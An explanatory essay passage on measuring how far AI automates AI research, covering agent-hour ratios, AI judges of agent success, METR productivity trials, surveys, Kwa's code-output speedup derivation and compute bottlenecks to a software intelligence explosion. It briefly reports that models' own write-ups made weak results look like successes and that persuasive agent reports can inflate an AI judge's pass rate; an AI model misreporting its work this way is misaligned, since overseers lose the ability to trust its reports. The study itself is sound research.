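
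A high share of the code doesn't mean that AI has taken over the same share of programmers' former work. Suppose a programmer still writes 100 lines a day, as she always has, while an agent adds 400 lines that nobody would have written before. AI's share is 80%, but it has replaced none of her work. Anthropic's figures alone don't rule this out, because code output per engineer had risen eightfold. If AI wrote 80% of that, engineers wrote the remaining fifth, which is 1.6 times their old output. But Anthropic also says that its engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it, and one employee had written none for about five months. AI has clearly replaced much of the engineers' former coding, but the 80% doesn't measure how much.

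Counting agent hours covers more kinds of work than counting code. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agent total had been lower than the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August ratio to 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. Hours are added up across agents, so four agents running for an hour each count as four hours, and the running time of any agents those four start is also included.

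An hour of an agent's time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Mara's agent ran day and night for six weeks on its project. That is 1,008 hours, or 126 eight-hour workdays, if you count the time it spent waiting for chips. Mara thought the project would have taken her 25 workdays alone, and she still spent two on it, so by her estimate the agent's 126 workdays saved 23 of hers. Another agent might take ten minutes to find a bug that she would have needed all day to find.

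Different companies' ratios aren't comparable either. OpenAI's 3.1 covers its research organisation, where "researcher" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and it misses some agent use because the tools change quickly. Anthropic's 6 to 1 compares interactive agents with employees. The higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic had automated twice as much.

An average also doesn't show how widely researchers differ in their use of AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of AI output a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Much of the agents' time therefore probably goes to a minority of researchers who run many agents at once.

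The number of human interventions is a better guide to how independently agents work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one intervention. But a one-word correction counts the same as an afternoon spent fixing the project, and the count can fall either because agents have improved or because researchers have stopped checking their work. It can also rise as agents improve, because people give them harder tasks that need more help. OpenAI partly accounts for difficulty by grouping tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

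Counting interventions also doesn't measure AI's share of research, because it covers only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, rather than all of their work. If researchers gave agents only the easiest tenth of their work, the agents might need no help and still do only a tenth of it.

### Researchers' time, hiring and spending

The other approach is to track what happens to a laboratory's staff and budget as it uses AI. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of automation and its effects, several of which take this approach.

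One measure is how researchers spend their time. Software could use AI to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, reading papers, instructing agents and reviewing their output. A large shift from doing research to instructing and reviewing agents would be strong evidence of automation. Anthropic's staff already seem to be making this shift. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees taking up "meta-work", which means building tools to see what their agents are doing and monitoring them. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produce would take half the working week.

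The software would not record time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the way home. It also can't measure how tiring the work is, and an hour of reviewing unfamiliar code may take more effort than an hour of writing code. Employees might also reasonably object to being watched this closely.

The number of researchers a lab employs may be a late sign of automation. Chan and colleagues warn that it could stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete. As long as agents depend on people for direction, each person who can direct them well is worth more than before. The kinds of people a lab hires may change sooner. Junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as its agents have done more hours of work, and its hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy over technical knowledge. These changes fit with agents taking over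 the work of junior staff, although companies also change their hiring for other reasons.

The capital share, which is the fraction of research and development spending that goes to compute, should also rise as AI replaces paid labour. But it rises too when a lab pays for a larger training run. If a lab spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on everything else, its capital share is 80%. If it then doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%, even though AI is doing no more of the research.

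A breakdown of compute by use helps to separate the two. Extra compute is weak evidence of automation if it goes to training, and much stronger evidence if it goes to running models for the lab's own researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing this internal use with the compute that serves customers, because both grow when a company grows. More efficient models complicate the comparison, since they could let agents do twice as much research on the same number of chips. In its September statement, Anthropic measures compute allocation, AI's share of research and the oversight of agents.

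### Who makes the important decisions

These measures don't capture much about high-level planning, which takes little time, few tokens and hardly any money. Chan and colleagues therefore propose surveying the people who make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run or how to divide compute between teams. The survey could be part of the form people already fill in to approve the decision. Respondents would report whether AI came up with the options, analysed the data or drafted the memo, and whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged.

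The last of these questions is especially useful because a person can formally approve a decision that an AI system effectively made. People may not answer it honestly, since few would want to admit approving an expensive training run because an agent told them to. Chan and colleagues also propose that labs list which actions agents may take without approval. Such a list is easier to check than a survey, but it shows only what the rules require, and approval can become a formality.

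These decisions deserve more attention than their weight in any total would suggest. If AI leads 59 of 60 equally weighted tasks and people lead only the last, setting the research direction, AI's share is 98%, but the lab may still move only as fast as people can choose directions. If AI then takes over that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the share rises only from 98% to 100%. Chan and colleagues also point out that most such measures record automation only after it has happened, so there may be little time left to react.

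### Tasks that appear and disappear

The work changes while people are measuring it. The researcher with 20 hours of coding might now spend 6 hours a week reading her agent's logs, which she never had to do before. Weighting tasks by her old hours gives this reading a weight of zero. If AI later took over the reading too, its share under that weighting would stay at 50%, even though she would get back 6 hours a week.

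Other tasks disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises a project's main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share what they have learned in another way. It isn't clear whether such a task counts as automated, because people have stopped doing it but AI hasn't taken it over.

Small choices about which tasks to count can change AI's share substantially. If AI leads 15 tasks on a list of 60, its share is 25%. Removing five tasks that nobody does any more raises the share to 27%. Adding ten new tasks that exist only because of the agents, such as having one agent check another's code, raises it to 38% if AI leads them all, even though AI has not taken over any of the work that people used to do.

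A lab that wants to follow a trend should therefore rate the original list of tasks each time and report new tasks separately. This approach still fails if AI eventually makes progress in ways unlike anything human researchers do. Epoch AI acknowledges that its list would then miss most of what was happening and need rewriting.

### When AI grades AI

Labs produce too many agent sessions for people to read, so they often have AI judge them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. At Anthropic, a copy of Claude judged whether Claude Code had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. By this measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

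A judge can be fairly accurate and still distort the result. Suppose agents succeed at half their tasks, and the judge passes 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The measured success rate will be 57.5%. If the next model is no better at the tasks but writes more persuasive reports, so the judge passes 40% of the failures, the measured rate rises to 67.5%. This is a realistic worry, since in Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method, the models' own write-ups made weak results look like successes. A judge built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots.

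Errors matter even more for rare kinds of work. If planning makes up 1% of what agents write, and a classifier wrongly labels 2% of everything else as planning, it will label about 3% of the total as planning, and two thirds of that will be something else.

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and leaving out the unclear ones can make the rates too high or too low. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are unclear, counting only the clear ones gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The figures are likely to be least reliable for open-ended research, where they matter most, because it probably has more unclear outcomes than debugging does.

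People can check an AI judge by grading a random sample of sessions themselves, ideally without seeing its verdicts. They can also look at behaviour that no AI system has graded. For example, OpenAI counted the questions researchers posted each day in one of its main internal channels for technical support. The number fell during 2026, and as far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. This suggests that researchers were getting help elsewhere or needed less of it. The count doesn't measure AI's share of the work, but it supports the claim that agents have taken over a real part of it.

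### Checking the figures from outside

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate these numbers. A high share of AI-led research can impress investors and recruits. Chan and colleagues also think a company might understate its automation for fear that the government would intervene. They recommend that outside organisations corroborate the figures or collect the data themselves with a standard method, which would also make it possible to compare labs.

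Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor measures like the AI-led share, and to give them access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. An outside assessment published in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how hard it is to make the results public. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

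METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than a company's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies give governments their most sensitive figures, such as how they divide their compute, in confidence. Those figures might then be published only as totals for the whole industry, so the public would know how automated AI research was overall, but not which company had automated the most.

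## Measuring how much faster researchers work

Estimating the researcher speedup requires working out how much the same people would have produced without AI. Mara could only guess at this for her own project.

Three methods improve on one person's guess. A randomized trial withholds AI from randomly chosen tasks and compares how long tasks take with and without it. A survey collects many people's guesses, so at least the random errors tend to cancel out. An output count uses something a company already records, such as lines of code, to estimate how much extra research the extra output could represent. Results so far range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a fourfold speedup. Some of that range is explained by how much AI improved between the first measurement and the last, but the methods also give different results for the same period.

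### Trials, and developers who won't work without AI

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. It remains more useful as evidence about people's judgement. The experts were assessing work they had just done on projects they knew well, and they were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

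METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Neither estimate rules out that AI had no effect.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some declined to join a study that would ban AI on half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

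If developers hold back even a few tasks from a trial, the results can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If she leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

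The trial's data provide some evidence for this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, so the tasks they withheld probably had larger gains than the ones they submitted.

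Other problems were smaller. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. People who ran agents often did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR considers the results a likely lower bound, and its *Progress Report* (2026) called the method unreliable.

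The design also gets less reliable as AI improves, because the people who would lose the most by working without AI are the first to refuse. Their refusals are some evidence of a large speedup but not proof, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

One way around the reluctance is to let everyone use AI and randomize which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design, published in November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing model), using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to match the result reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

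The 1.8 speedup is the gain from one model to the next, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But a task with a fixed score, like this one, suits AI especially well. The pilot also counted only the hours people actively worked, so a model that needed less supervision would do well even if it finished no sooner. The task speedup for this one well-chosen task is probably larger than the speedup for a researcher's whole job.

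METR has also looked for an upper bound on the speedup from AI, using 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff's ordinary work with Claude Code. This method doesn't require banning anyone from using AI, but the transcripts cover only the work that people chose to give to an agent.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians for three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

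AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value, because people take on different tasks once AI makes them quick. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Say the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI did nothing for the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it, a speedup of 3.9. But without AI the academic would not have built the website, and the research would have lost very little. This is a common way to overestimate the benefits of AI, and it affects any measure that values a task by the hours it would have taken by hand.

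Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, but people find it hard to estimate. METR asked respondents how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it in the same time. Someone who would have needed twice as long should answer a half, but the two sets of answers didn't match up. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, their team would have to hire as a replacement. Adding people is less efficient than speeding up one person, so METR expected larger numbers here, but didn't clearly get them. Many respondents may have had a general sense that AI helps a lot and given roughly the same number each time.

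METR checked the most extreme answers, which came from seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or just more cautious.

The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI were probably more likely to do so. On the same question, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The rise is somewhat more believable than the levels, since a person who exaggerates may do so by a similar factor each time. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and the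 trial METR ran around that date found that AI slowed developers down.

Anthropic got a higher figure from its own staff. In March 2026, it polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released, as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimates should exclude work like the academic's website, but they may still include low-value tasks within a project, such as an elaborate chart nobody needed.

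Anthropic's staff could have gained more than METR's respondents because they had a stronger model and long experience with agents. But Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than the poll suggests, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take by hand, which has the same flaw as the website example. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The March poll fixed only the small sample.

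In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found either that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or that the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

Ryan Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that when Anthropic first reported the fourfold figure, nobody outside the company could tell what it meant. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which again counts every low-value task in full. It could also mean that AI was as useful as having four times as many staff, or as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The last meaning is the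 strongest, because a staff four times the size usually achieves less than the original staff would at four times the speed.

Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain in the strongest sense very unlikely. He guessed about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. He calls his figure a low-confidence guess, so it doesn't refute the poll. He also said that if he was wrong, he would cut his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. The poll can't settle whether the gain is closer to 1.5 or 4, though the difference matters a great deal to forecasters.

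### Why one faster task gives a limited gain

When only part of a job speeds up, the rest limits how much faster the whole job can get. This rule from computing is called Amdahl's law. The formula for speeding up part of a model's code expresses the law, which applies equally to a researcher's week. If an agent made coding ten times faster for the researcher who spent 20 hours of her 40-hour week on it, she could do the same work in 22 hours, a speedup of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speedup would be only 2.

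To work four times as fast, she would have to finish her 40-hour week's work in ten hours. Faster coding alone can't save that much time, so AI would also have to at least double her speed at reading, planning, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. This is a reason to doubt that agents that mainly code could give her a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. As staff produced more code, human code review became a bottleneck. The company also has far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue.

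But Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher does the same mix of work as before, only faster. When code takes less time to write, she may use more of it. Instead of thinking for a day about which of three experiments to run, she can have an agent write all three, replacing some of her thinking with code. Mara's agent did something like this when it ran 200 experiments where Mara would have picked 40. If the mix of work never changed, the researcher's code output could at most double, because her total output could at most double, whereas code output per person at Anthropic rose eightfold.

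### From eight times the code to a researcher speedup

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise implies. He compared the second quarter of 2026 with 2021–2024, when Anthropic's code output per engineer was steady. He first assumed that all the extra code was as good as the old code, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helped only with coding.

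He then needed a rule for how code and other work combine into research. The simplest standard one in economics is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, here 0.5, and each quantity is relative to its old level. Under this rule, the best way to divide the week stays the same however fast coding becomes. The researcher still spends half her time on other work, so that stays at 1, and her code output rises to 8. The researcher speedup is therefore

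8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.8.

This speedup is above the Amdahl limit of 2 because extra code can now substitute for some of the other work. It is far below 8 because each additional line of code adds less than the one before.

The Cobb-Douglas rule fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. Nobody knows the true value for code and other research work, so Kwa also used the general form,

research output = [β × (code)^ρ + (1 − β) × (other work)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

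Let *g* be the number of times more code a researcher writes per hour of coding. If she divides her time in the best way, her speedup *U* is

*U* = [β × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)).

Anthropic hasn't published *g*. It has published the rise in total code output, *M*, which also depends on how many hours people now spend coding. The best share of time to spend on coding is β × *g*^(σ − 1) / *U*^(σ − 1). Dividing this by the old share β gives the change in coding hours, and multiplying by *g* gives the change in code:

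*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1).

For any σ, one can set *M* to 8, solve for *g* and then find *U*. If σ is 2, for example, *U* is (*g* + 1)/2 and *M* is 2*g*²/(*g* + 1). Setting this to 8 gives *g* ≈ 4.8 and *U* ≈ 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Code per hour of coding (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
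| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The speedup hardly changes between rows, even though they describe very different laboratories. When code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers cut their coding to about 7 hours of a 40-hour week. To produce eight times the code in that time, they must be coding 23 times faster. Most of their gain comes from the 13 hours freed for other work. When code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they code for 33 hours a week. Much of the eightfold rise in code comes from the extra hours, so AI must have sped up coding less, but the code is worth more to them.

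So a higher σ has two opposite effects on the estimate. It lowers the coding speedup that one infers from the same amount of code, and it raises the value of a given coding speedup. Near σ = 1, the proportional change in *U* for each unit of σ is about

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*].

The first term in the brackets is the extra value and the second is the lower inferred speedup. They cancel when ln *M* is 2, which is when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's factor of 8 is close enough to this that the estimate changes by only about 2% for each unit of σ.

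This is a coincidence and won't last if code output keeps growing. If code output had risen fiftyfold, the same formulas would give a speedup of 3.7 with σ at 0.5 and 13.5 with σ at 2, so the estimated speedup would depend heavily on the elasticity.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but he says he is very unsure of it. With Cobb-Douglas, a share of one third gives a speedup of 8^(1/3) = 2, and a share of 60% gives about 3.5.

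### If the extra code is worth less

The speedup estimate of the square root of 8, about 2.83, holds only if the new code is like the old. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick plot, much more than code that a large training run depends on. Kwa modelled this by assuming that when AI makes low-stakes code 27 times faster, it makes high-stakes code only three times faster. Less valuable lines then make up more of the eightfold rise, and the researcher speedup falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 for low-stakes shares between 30% and 90% of the old coding time.

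AI code may also use more lines to do the same thing. METR's 2025 trial gives a rough measure of this. Among the ten developers who completed both tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't, code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed. Kwa used a central figure of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, to reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4. The researcher speedup is then 1.84 to 2.08 when the split between low- and high-stakes code is included.

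Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about half of the rise. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it reached 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. To explain that growth, AI code with the same functionality would have had to get much longer within six months, and in his experience the newer models aren't much wordier. But he notes that people who no longer have time to read their agents' code may stop noticing how bloated it is.

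Code that does something new but hardly worth doing is a harder problem. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web interface for watching long agent runs and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The general formula allows for each extra line being worth less than the last, but people may write more of this code than it predicts. Kwa suggests a minimum value for such code. If AI makes a task at most 25 times faster, and someone spends an hour on it instead of an hour of core coding by hand, then each hour the task would have taken by hand is worth at least 4% of an hour of core coding.

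That floor, like the whole derivation, assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. They may not, because directing agents can be more fun than writing a careful plan, and a company that celebrates its use of AI may encourage people to direct agents. The eightfold rise in lines of code therefore isn't enough to establish whether the extra code is useful. Kwa takes the rise as evidence that it is, because sensible researchers wouldn't otherwise produce so much code, but a sceptic could take it as evidence that researchers are producing too much.

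The count is also an average over everyone who contributes code at Anthropic, including people who work on products. If they account for much of the increase, researchers have gained less. A few people running many agents could also raise the average without much change for the rest.

Kwa's figure could also be too low, because he assumed that AI helps only with code. If it made the other half of the job even 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Weighing all this, he thinks the researcher speedup from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

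Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush finds a twofold speedup plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from one metric, when no single metric can yet show what is going on. He suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

The gap between 1.6 and 2.5 matters for how fast AI improves, which also depends on compute. Anthropic could narrow the gap with data it already has or could easily collect. It could compare how many lines people and AI need for the same function, and estimate how much of the merged code anyone still uses a few months later. It could also record how researchers now divide their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, σ is probably close to 1. A large shift towards coding would suggest either that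 code is a good substitute for other research work or that people are writing more code than they should.

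## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Whether the researcher speedup at Anthropic is closer to 1.6 or 2.5, progress on its models will speed up by less, because it also depends on compute for experiments and training runs. A rough formula can estimate how much less.

### The forward calculation

The first step goes from the researcher speedup to the research speedup. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests

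research speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45,

where experiment compute is relative to what the lab would otherwise have had. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that a lab whose staff worked twice as fast, with twice the experiment compute, would make progress twice as fast. If only the staff speed up, the lab gains less. With Kwa's simplest estimate of the researcher speedup, 2.83, and no extra compute, the research speedup is 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77.

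The second step adds training compute. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute have each supplied half of recent AI progress. If training compute keeps growing as before, then

progress speedup = 0.5 × 1.77 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 1.4.

For example, suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, threefold from bigger training runs and threefold from better algorithms. If algorithms then improve 1.77 times as fast, they become about seven times as efficient in a year (3^1.77), so effective compute grows 21-fold. The ninefold growth that used to take a year now takes a little under nine months.

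Nobody has measured the exponents or the even split. Greenblatt himself credits algorithms with about two thirds of progress, and he finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The results vary quite a lot:

| Researcher speedup | Labour exponent | Research speedup | Progress speedup, algorithms supply half | Progress speedup, algorithms supply two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
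| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 0.55 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| 2.83 | 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.83 | 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 1.51 |
| 2.83 | 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.54 | 1.71 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.57 | 1.76 |

Uncertainty about the labour exponent matters almost as much as the whole dispute over how much faster researchers work. AI progress doesn't double in any of these rows. For it to double, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast with Greenblatt's numbers, or 7.4 times as fast if algorithms account for only half of progress.

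The calculation also assumes that the agents don't use chips that experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If agents took a fifth of a lab's experiment compute, the research speedup would fall from 1.77 to 1.60.

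### Can labour make up for missing experiments?

Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute. For a modest speedup, other values give similar answers. For a very large increase in labour, they don't. The table keeps Greenblatt's weights and today's experiment compute and changes only the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speedup with 2.83 times the labour | Research speedup with 1,000 times the labour |
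|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 45 |
| 2 | 1.9 | about 320 |

A thousandfold increase is plausible. GovAI estimates that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, if running costs are similar to today's, one leading developer's compute could run AI equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But with an elasticity of 0.5, these researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments, and progress would never be much more than twice as fast.

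Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what labs buy. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a lab that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. A lab that needs both will hardly change the mix. The elasticity σ is therefore the slope in

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

The regression used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and allowed the constant to differ between labs. The estimated slope was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes.

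Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. If a lab can learn only from experiments near the size of its largest model, then a model ten times as big makes every useful experiment ten times as big. The number of experiments the lab can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. With this adjustment, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

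The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Over the decade, a unit of computation got much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on computation. Buyers do this when the cheaper thing can replace the more expensive one. But models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment got more expensive relative to wages, and labs still spent a growing share on those experiments, as buyers do when they can't do without something.

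Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate is fragile too, falling from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

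The dispute therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. Labs already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and GovAI thinks more research could improve those predictions. But labs may learn less and less from small experiments as the largest models grow. If a lab can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many, but that large gain comes only once. To escape the bottleneck for good, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are smaller relative to the largest models.

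Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes the optimistic side, arguing that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than one input can replace another in the industries economists usually study. A researcher with more time can choose experiments more carefully and so run fewer of them. Mara, for example, thought she would have needed only a fifth as many experiments as her agent ran.

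In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and less time. Anyone who expects that lab to make much less progress should also expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

The first half of this is hard to deny, but the second doesn't follow from it. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Greenblatt's weights, cutting labour to a tenth cuts the rate of progress to about a sixth, while multiplying labour by ten only doubles it. Even if labour is the bottleneck when it is scarce, compute can become the bottleneck once labour is plentiful. The thought experiment rules out the view that researchers hardly matter, but it can't show how much adding more of them would speed up progress.

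Labs could get better evidence by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Ideas get harder to find

So far the calculation gives the speed of research at one moment. Maintaining that speed is harder, because each discovery can be made only once and later improvements take more effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that is now used up.

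Economists usually describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research effort, then

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ / *A*^β.

Here δ is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As *A* rises, growth slows unless *R* rises too.

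This means that a one-off speedup makes progress faster only for a while. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a lab has been tripling both its research effort and its algorithmic efficiency every year. AI then raises research effort once, by a factor of 1.77, and effort keeps tripling every year from that higher level. At first, progress is 1.77 times as fast. But the lab also uses up ideas faster, so growth in efficiency gradually returns to threefold a year. The lab ends up with algorithms 1.77 times as efficient as it would otherwise have had, which puts it about six months ahead.

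The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would also slow the progress that Kwa projects. If compute grew eightfold in two years and the researcher speedup reached 3.52, Greenblatt's formula would put research effort at 5.1 times its old level, and Kwa concludes that progress would be 5.1 times as fast. This assumes that ideas would remain as easy to find as they are now. But on the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, labs have had to increase research effort about threefold a year just to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace, so much of the extra effort would go into maintaining the current pace.

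For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, better AI has to raise research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find. The simplest case is a lab where AI does all the research. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then accelerates only if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1, where *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient, so the workforce grows by more than the lab needs for the next doubling. If *r* is 0.8, algorithms become only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows down.

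Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). GovAI calculates that with *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of progress after full automation would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress.

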